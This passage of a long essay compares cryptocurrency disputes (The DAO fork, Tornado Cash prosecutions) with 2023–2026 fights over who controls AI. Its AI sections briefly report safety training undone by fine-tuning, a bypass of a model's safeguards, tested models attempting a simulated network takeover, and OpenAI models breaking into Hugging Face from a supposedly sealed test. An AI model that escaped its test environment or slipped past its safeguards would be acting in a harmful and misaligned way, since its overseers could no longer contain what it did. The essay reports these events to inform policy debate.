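2. Competing computers, called miners, gather recent payments into a block. Each miner adds a number and calculates a fingerprint of the whole block, then changes the number and tries again until the fingerprint is low enough to meet a target.
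3. The first to succeed publishes the block and collects new coins and fees. This happens about every ten minutes.
4. The other miners check the block and start work on the next one, which includes the fingerprint of the last.

If two versions of the record compete, the software follows the one that took the most work to produce. Nakamoto's paper calls this the longest chain, but Harding points out in *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* that some blocks take more work than others. To take back a payment, a cheat would have to redo the block containing it and every later block faster than all the other miners extend the record. The chance of ever catching up from six blocks behind is the cheat's share of computing power divided by everyone else's share, raised to the sixth power. That is about 1 in 531,000 for a cheat with 10% of the power and about 1 in 161 for one with 30%. A cheat with more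 than half is certain to succeed eventually.

A majority could therefore spend its own coins twice and keep other people's payments out of the record. But it could not take Bob's coins, because it could not forge his signature. In the summer of 2020 an attacker rented enough computing power to gain a majority on a smaller currency, Ethereum Classic, and spent about $5.6 million of its coins twice.

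The software also fixes how many new coins miners receive, and halves the number about every four years. When a forum member asked who would adjust the supply as more people joined, Nakamoto said nobody could, because that would require a trusted party. Nakamoto expected the price to rise instead, which might attract more users. That gave early owners a financial reason to recruit others. But Nakamoto seems never to have spent a holding of roughly a million coins. Unless Nakamoto died or lost the keys, that is unusually good evidence of acting on principle.

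### The DAO

Ethereum, which started in 2015, also runs smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. In the spring of 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into a smart contract called The DAO, and they would vote on how to invest it (Rodrigues 2019, *Law and the Blockchain*). The DAO's written terms said that nothing in them could add to the obligations in its code.

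An investor could leave the DAO by moving his share into a new fund. The contract paid out the share before it reduced his balance. On 17 June someone used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance was reduced, so the contract kept paying. Gerard recalls in *The DAO* that five days earlier Stephan Tual, of the company that had written the code, had declared that this kind of bug put no DAO funds at risk.

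Fortune (2016) reported on an open letter in which someone claiming to be the attacker said they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature of the code. Estimates put the ether's value at about $50 million to $60 million. The claim was defensible under the contract's own rules, but hardly any investor could have understood that those rules allowed this.

The code locked the ether in the new fund for about four weeks, which gave others time to react. Exchanges suspended trading at the developers' request. A group of volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether out of the attacker's reach, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*. Vice reported that Ethereum inventor Vitalik Buterin and others suggested two remedies. Miners could refuse all payments from the attacker's account, or everyone could install software that changed the record and gave the money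 back. The developers abandoned the first plan after researchers found that it would let vandals clog the network.

The owners of only about 5.5% of all ether voted in an informal poll on the second plan, and most of them approved it. On 20 July most miners switched to the new software. It moved the ether to a recovery address, where investors could exchange their tokens for it, as LexBlog explains. A few developers had written the change and persuaded the exchanges and the largest miners to accept it.

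Some investors objected even though they would get their money back. Ou wrote in *Contracts, Code, and Complexity* that she would rather let the hacker keep her ether, because she "did not sign up for third-party adjudication". The dissenters kept running the old record, in which the theft had not been reversed, as Ethereum Classic. That September, CoinDesk (2016) reported that the attacker seemed to be collecting the money there and had sent about $1,500 of it to an account linked to Ethereum Classic's developers.

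The dissenters were right that the rescue set no reliable rule. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract that other people's digital wallets depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million. The owners asked for a similar change to the record but did not get it. *Smart contracts beyond the age of innocence* (Bentham's Gaze, 2016), which security researchers published on the day of the DAO theft, had recommended building some outside check into any contract that guards large sums. With such a check, investors would at least have known in advance who could step in.

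### Exchanges, pools and issuers

Keeping your own keys is awkward, and nobody can replace them if you lose them. Most people therefore leave their coins with an exchange, a company that can freeze an account much as a bank can. Binance handled more than a third of trading on such exchanges in 2025. *Those Hyping Blockchain Need to Learn Internet History* (Sherman, 2023) compares the promoters of blockchains to Barlow's generation, who also assumed that a new technical design would break up existing power.

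Miners combine their efforts in pools to get a steadier income. In late 2025 two pools, Foundry and AntPool, assembled nearly half of Bitcoin's blocks. Their control is limited because members can switch to other pools. In 2014 many miners left the pool GHash.io when it approached half of Bitcoin's computing power. Governments have also found mining hard to suppress. China banned it in 2021, when a large part of the world's miners were there, and Bitcoin's computing power fell by about half. It recovered within months as miners set up in other countries, much as the copying explanation predicts.

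Stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar, bring back a central controller, the issuer. At the end of 2025, two issuers, Tether and Circle, accounted for more than four-fifths of the roughly $300 billion in circulation. By then Tether had frozen more than $3 billion of its tokens, often at the police's request. In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which requires American issuers to hold safe reserves and to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to.

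Much of the industry wanted that law, and its companies and investors had spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections. Commercial interest explains this, not the founders' distrust of government. Trump also had money at stake, since two of his companies own 80% of a token that carries his name, according to Prospect's *Tech bros used to be progressive. What happened?*. An analysis cited there found that 764,000 small investors had lost money on the token, while 58 accounts had each made at least $10 million.

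### Who got their money back

Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $3.4 billion in thefts in 2025. Fraud costs more. Americans reported $9.3 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency to the FBI in 2024, and many victims never report. The largest cases had very different outcomes, as these examples, some of them from Prospect, show:

| Case | Loss | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
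| Mt. Gox, an exchange that failed in 2014 | About 850,000 bitcoins, of which the company later found 200,000 | Repayments in bitcoin began in 2024 |
| OneCoin, a fraud that ran from 2014 to 2017 | More than $4 billion | Most victims have recovered little or nothing |
| Terra, a stablecoin that collapsed in 2022 | About $40 billion in market value | Investors could claim a small part through a bankruptcy court |
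| FTX, an exchange that failed in 2022 | About $8 billion of customers' money | Most customers were due more than their accounts had been worth in dollars |
| Bybit, an exchange that North Korean hackers robbed in 2025 | $1.46 billion | The company covered its customers' losses |

FTX's repayments to bitcoin holders fell far short of what their coins would have been worth. The court valued each bitcoin at about $16,900, its price when the company failed. A customer who had owned one bitcoin was due roughly $20,000, but a bitcoin cost about $100,000 when payments began in 2025.

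FTX and Bybit customers recovered money because they had a company to claim against, and FTX customers could also go through a bankruptcy court. Unlike The DAO's investors, people who lose money to a flaw in a smart contract usually have to rely on the thief to return it or on police to trace the coins.

### Tornado Cash

Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* explains that payments on a public blockchain pass between addresses that stand in for names. But anyone who learns which address is Alice's can look up everything it has paid. Tornado Cash, which started on Ethereum in 2019, lets her move money to a new address without showing that it came from her old one. She pays a standard sum, such as 10 ether, into a smart contract that pools it with many other people's deposits. Later she gives the contract a mathematical proof that she made one of the deposits, without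 revealing which, and it pays the same sum to the new address. This gives her much the same privacy as Chaum's envelope, but without a bank.

In May 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main pools. They kept running a website that made the pools easy to use, and they owned tokens whose value depended on the service.

In August 2022 the Treasury forbade Americans to use Tornado Cash. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. The $7 billion was close to the total of all deposits, and Elliptic, a tracing firm, could link only about $1.5 billion to crime. Nobody could switch the software off, but the order still had some effect. By that November, nearly four-fifths of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out Tornado Cash payments, although the remaining blocks still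 carried them.

Six users sued, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase funded their case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for them. Sanctions law lets the Treasury block foreigners' property, but the judges held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because no one could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

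The ruling did not settle whether the developers had committed a crime. In May 2024 a Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. American prosecutors charged the other two, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025).

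In March 2026 prosecutors decided to retry Storm on those two charges. Less than a week earlier, the Treasury had acknowledged that mixers can serve "legitimate financial privacy purposes", as DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial* reports. In August the judge set the retrial for 26 April 2027, but she had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

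Prosecutors say Storm knew that thieves were using the service, profited from it and could have screened customers. His supporters answer that a programmer should not go to prison for what strangers do with software he cannot stop. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an account by the industry group DeFi Education Fund, describes Tornado Cash as software that gives people financial privacy. Both arguments are partly right. Storm could have screened visitors to the website, but hackers could have bypassed it and sent money straight to the pools. The rulings that source code is speech help him defend the code he published more than the business the jury decided he ran.

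Courts have less difficulty when someone clearly runs the service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Sterlingov disputed the forensic evidence that linked him to the mixer.

### Does governance always return?

*No Mods, No Masters*, a 2025 paper by the law professors Grimmelmann and Sobel, argued that the dream of escaping all human control is "a mirage". Every community has disputes, they wrote, and once it grows past a moderate size, only a bureaucracy can settle them all. Their main subject is the moderation of online posts, which has become bureaucratic on one platform after another. They compared this pattern to evolution, in which many unrelated animals have come to look like crabs.

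Cryptocurrency supports the first half of their argument better than the second. The DAO's investors had a dispute that the code could not settle, and people settled it. Even Bitcoin needed people to intervene in August 2010, when a bug let someone create 184 billion coins. Nakamoto released a correction within hours, and miners replaced the faulty part of the record. But in both cases a few trusted programmers improvised, and Bitcoin still has no office that hears complaints about theft. Bureaucracy grew mainly in the exchanges and stablecoin companies, where customers wanted help and governments demanded checks.

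Defenders of cryptocurrency can accept that people will always govern it and still prefer it to a bank. Ethereum's dissenters lost the argument but kept their own version of the record, which a bank's customers cannot do. An alternative matters most to people whose government controls the banks. In October 2020 the Feminist Coalition, a Nigerian group that paid for food, medical care and lawyers for protesters against police violence, lost access to its bank account and switched to bitcoin. In Belarus, a fund used cryptocurrency to support people who had lost their jobs for opposing President Lukashenko. Buterin said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine so that the Russian government would not see who received the money.

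These are real benefits, though nobody has good figures on how many people use cryptocurrency this way, and North Korea's hackers rely on the same features. People who use cryptocurrency through a company also have less protection. In 2024 Nigeria blamed Binance for the fall of the naira and detained two of its executives, and the exchange stopped trading in the currency. Many people in Nigeria and Argentina now save in stablecoins to escape inflation. This means trusting the American dollar and a company that can freeze their savings instead of their own central bank.

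## 2023 to 2026: how these histories are used in the dispute over who should control AI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people arguing over who should control AI turned to historical precedents. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a statement calling for openness and broad access. Thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, much as biologists had paused their experiments in 1974.

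### RAND's comparison

Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, rated four older technologies on features that affect how governments can control them:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering in the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
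| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He gave AI no column of its own because he thinks the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive and reliant on equipment that inspectors can monitor, parts of the nuclear system might suit it, perhaps including an "IAEA for AI". If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.

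The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. Vermeer calls the history of encryption, which looks like the closest match, a cautionary tale. He warns against relying on limits to the spread of software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and against policies that set national security against the economy. For this kind of AI he prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, in which researchers agreed on the risks and trusted bodies turned their agreement into guidelines.

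His evidence on encryption is more mixed than the warning suggests. He thinks the export rules very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although determined users still got it. An official who only wanted to slow most people down for a few years could find that somewhat encouraging.

The genetic engineering comparison has a weakness too. Vermeer's "No" for military uses describes policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, which did not cover biological weapons. He doubts that AI researchers could repeat the biologists' pause. The biologists were a small group who broadly agreed on the danger, while many people who signed the 2023 letter ignored it themselves.

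### Can anyone control a file?

People who expect controls on AI to fail often argue that governments cannot stop people copying model weights, which are files, just as they could not stop people copying encryption software. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. But the model was closed, and the experimenters used its maker's own customization service, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented this. Gomes thinks that restricting open models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services.

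Some critics doubt that keeping a model's weights secret protects it. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker point out in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that attackers can extract training data and imitate a model just by sending it questions and studying the answers. But imitating a large model this way takes so many questions that its owner may notice.

The comparison with encryption works much less well for building a model. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP alone, while training a leading AI model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be a little over 5,000 chips, while the largest data centres have hundreds of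 thousands.

Running a copied model also takes equipment. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each took up four bits, they would fit in a 1.4-terabyte file, small enough for an ordinary hard disk. But to answer quickly, the model needs its weights in the chips' own fast memory. Holding them would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, a common size. A company or a criminal group could rent those, but few people have them at home.

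*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 worse at hacking than the best closed models. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the gap in hacking ability real but narrowing.

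The history of encryption therefore gives good reason to think that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. It is little help in judging whether governments can limit who trains the next model, because encryption never depended on scarce equipment, as training does.

Gomes would build the controls into the chips, so that inspectors could verify what they are running, and have an international body oversee them. AI developers have fewer alternatives to specialised chips than users had to the Clipper chip, whose job could be done by software. However, chips already in use lack these features, and Gomes acknowledges that the scheme raises questions about civil liberties.

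### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The leading American AI companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, so they can set terms for how the models are used. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Officials said they had no plans for either use, and that a supplier could not decide how the armed forces used what they bought.

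When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within a day, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work, which Altman said included the same two limits.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the label, and the case was still going on in the summer.

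The distrust was mutual. Anthropic doubted that existing law was enough to prevent abuse of AI surveillance, and officials did not want to rely on a supplier that might refuse them in a crisis. Anthropic gave up government business over the dispute, which suggests it acted at least partly on principle, though the publicity may have helped it with customers and staff.

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the military software company Palantir, used atomic history to criticize AI builders who distrust the government. In an essay on the website Pirate Wires, he wrote that they wrongly assume technical genius brings political wisdom, and that restricting AI in America only helps China. He argued that idealists of the nuclear age made a similar mistake and weakened their own country. Palantir profits when the military buys more software, so it has a stake in this argument. Sankar has a point that nobody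 elected the engineers, but his history is less convincing, because the atomic scientists' boldest proposal, international ownership, never took effect and the United States kept building bombs.

Satellite companies had already learned how much pressure a government can apply as a customer. The encryption cases are less useful here, because the cypherpunks were resisting government limits on encryption, while Anthropic wanted to restrict how the government used its product.

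### The export order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. The Trump administration had until then opposed regulating AI. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. He stated in the order that he did not intend to create a licensing requirement.

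Ten days later, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related public model, Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It also said the company had seen the technique find only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could find too.

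The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department used a law that lets officials tell a company in a private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular Chinese customers, but never to stop every foreigner from using a product.

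The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials approved a wider release in early July.

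Some critics thought the administration was continuing its feud over the military contract. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one commentator suspected that officials had not been seriously worried about the model. The restrictions on OpenAI are evidence against this view, since that company was on much better terms with the administration. But if Anthropic was right that rival models could find the same flaws, security concerns alone don't easily explain the choice of target.

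Officials in the 1990s could not recall exported software, but in 2026 two models became unavailable worldwide within hours of a single letter, because customers had been using them on servers Anthropic controlled. The satellite industry is a better precedent than software exports. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost a service without warning, as Ukraine did when it lost access to American satellite images. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these customers had no contractual remedy either.

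Court rulings on encryption may not help AI companies much. Judges protected source code partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read a trillion weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. Research papers have much stronger protection, so an attempt to classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act did with bomb design, would be easier to challenge than restrictions on weights.

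### Would governments abuse the power?

The administration finished its "voluntary" testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner wrote about the framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He warned that a president could give the latest models to his own party before an election, or delay a company's release while approving a competitor in which his family had invested. He presented both examples as hypothetical. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

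Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum had similar objections. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, had already called the programme involuntary licensing. Because the framework is secret, its critics face the problem that atomic scientists foresaw in the May-Johnson bill.

But without government control, the companies would decide who gets the best models. Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI did this themselves and often chose large customers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the government was now choosing. A White House official denied that it gave approvals. A company can favour its friends as easily as a president can, and the public can't vote it out. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds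 that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of important models that Stanford University tracked, so universities are poorly placed to offer an alternative.

These two dangers can exist at once. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to require public disclosure and let companies go to court. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open process. Both object mainly to unchecked discretion, as Froomkin did when he examined who could get Clipper's keys.

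Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework also exempts open-weight models made by American companies. Officials hoped to make AI safer without slowing innovation. But testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw an open model if someone finds a problem after release.

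### Company promises

Supporters of private rules can point out that Anthropic restricted Mythos before any official ordered it to. Gomes cites a finding that the number of companies publishing safety plans for their most advanced models more than doubled in 2025.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. In July 2023 seven of them made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security, and others joined later. Two years later Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed they had kept these commitments. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those companies may have had good security they did not describe, but outsiders could not tell.

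Companies can also drop a promise when it becomes a burden. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI, then broke up the research team within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping would do little good if its competitors carried on. That may be true, but it is also a reason for rules that bind every company.

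In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI believed was sealed off from the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. A rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would not have prevented the break-in.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) compares letting AI companies regulate themselves to Congress's handling of social media, which he considers a failure. The comparison is fair on accountability, since both Meta and the AI companies wrote rules they could later change. It is less useful for predicting harm, because an AI model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas a harmful post usually does its damage after publication.

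### Whom AI researchers trust

Many AI researchers distrust companies as much as they distrust governments. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States in late 2024, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Distrust of companies was more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those who worked for a company (39%). Even so, 56% of all the experts worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

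An earlier survey, carried out by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in the autumn of 2019, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much they trusted particular institutions. The 524 who responded were 17% of those contacted. They had most trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national armies, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. Most (58%) strongly opposed other researchers working on weapons that kill without human control.

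That did not mean they rejected all military work. In a Georgetown University survey of 160 American AI professionals at about the same time, more than a third felt positive about working on research funded by the Department of Defense, about a quarter felt negative, and the rest were neutral.

These surveys were all done before the disputes of 2026, which may have changed opinions, but they suggest that distrust of government does not lead most AI researchers to want companies left alone. In a Quinnipiac poll of the American public, cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91% wanted safety rules.

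### Asking for rules and disputing them

AI companies have asked for regulation more openly than the encryption industry ever did, but their support depends on the terms. Altman proposed licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By June 2026, after the administration's sudden restrictions, some people in the industry wished for regulation like President Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). They seem to have worried more about unpredictability than about regulation.

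State laws are another point of dispute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, none of which has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

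| Proposal | Who would test the models | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent bodies | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent bodies | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer | Government staff inside the companies | Tests before a company uses a model even internally, with possible limits on how fast its abilities grow |

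The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to distrust of the companies. Its internal tests would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, whereas Section 230 protected online services from many lawsuits.

The older cases raise doubts about how well any of these regulators would work. The atomic consultants of 1946 doubted that good scientists would become inspectors, and government evaluators could be just as hard to recruit if AI companies paid far more. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it could have the same conflict of interest that helped end the Atomic Energy Commission.

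Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. The biologists who lobbied Congress in 1977 feared that a law could not keep up with their research, and AI is changing much faster than genetic engineering did then.
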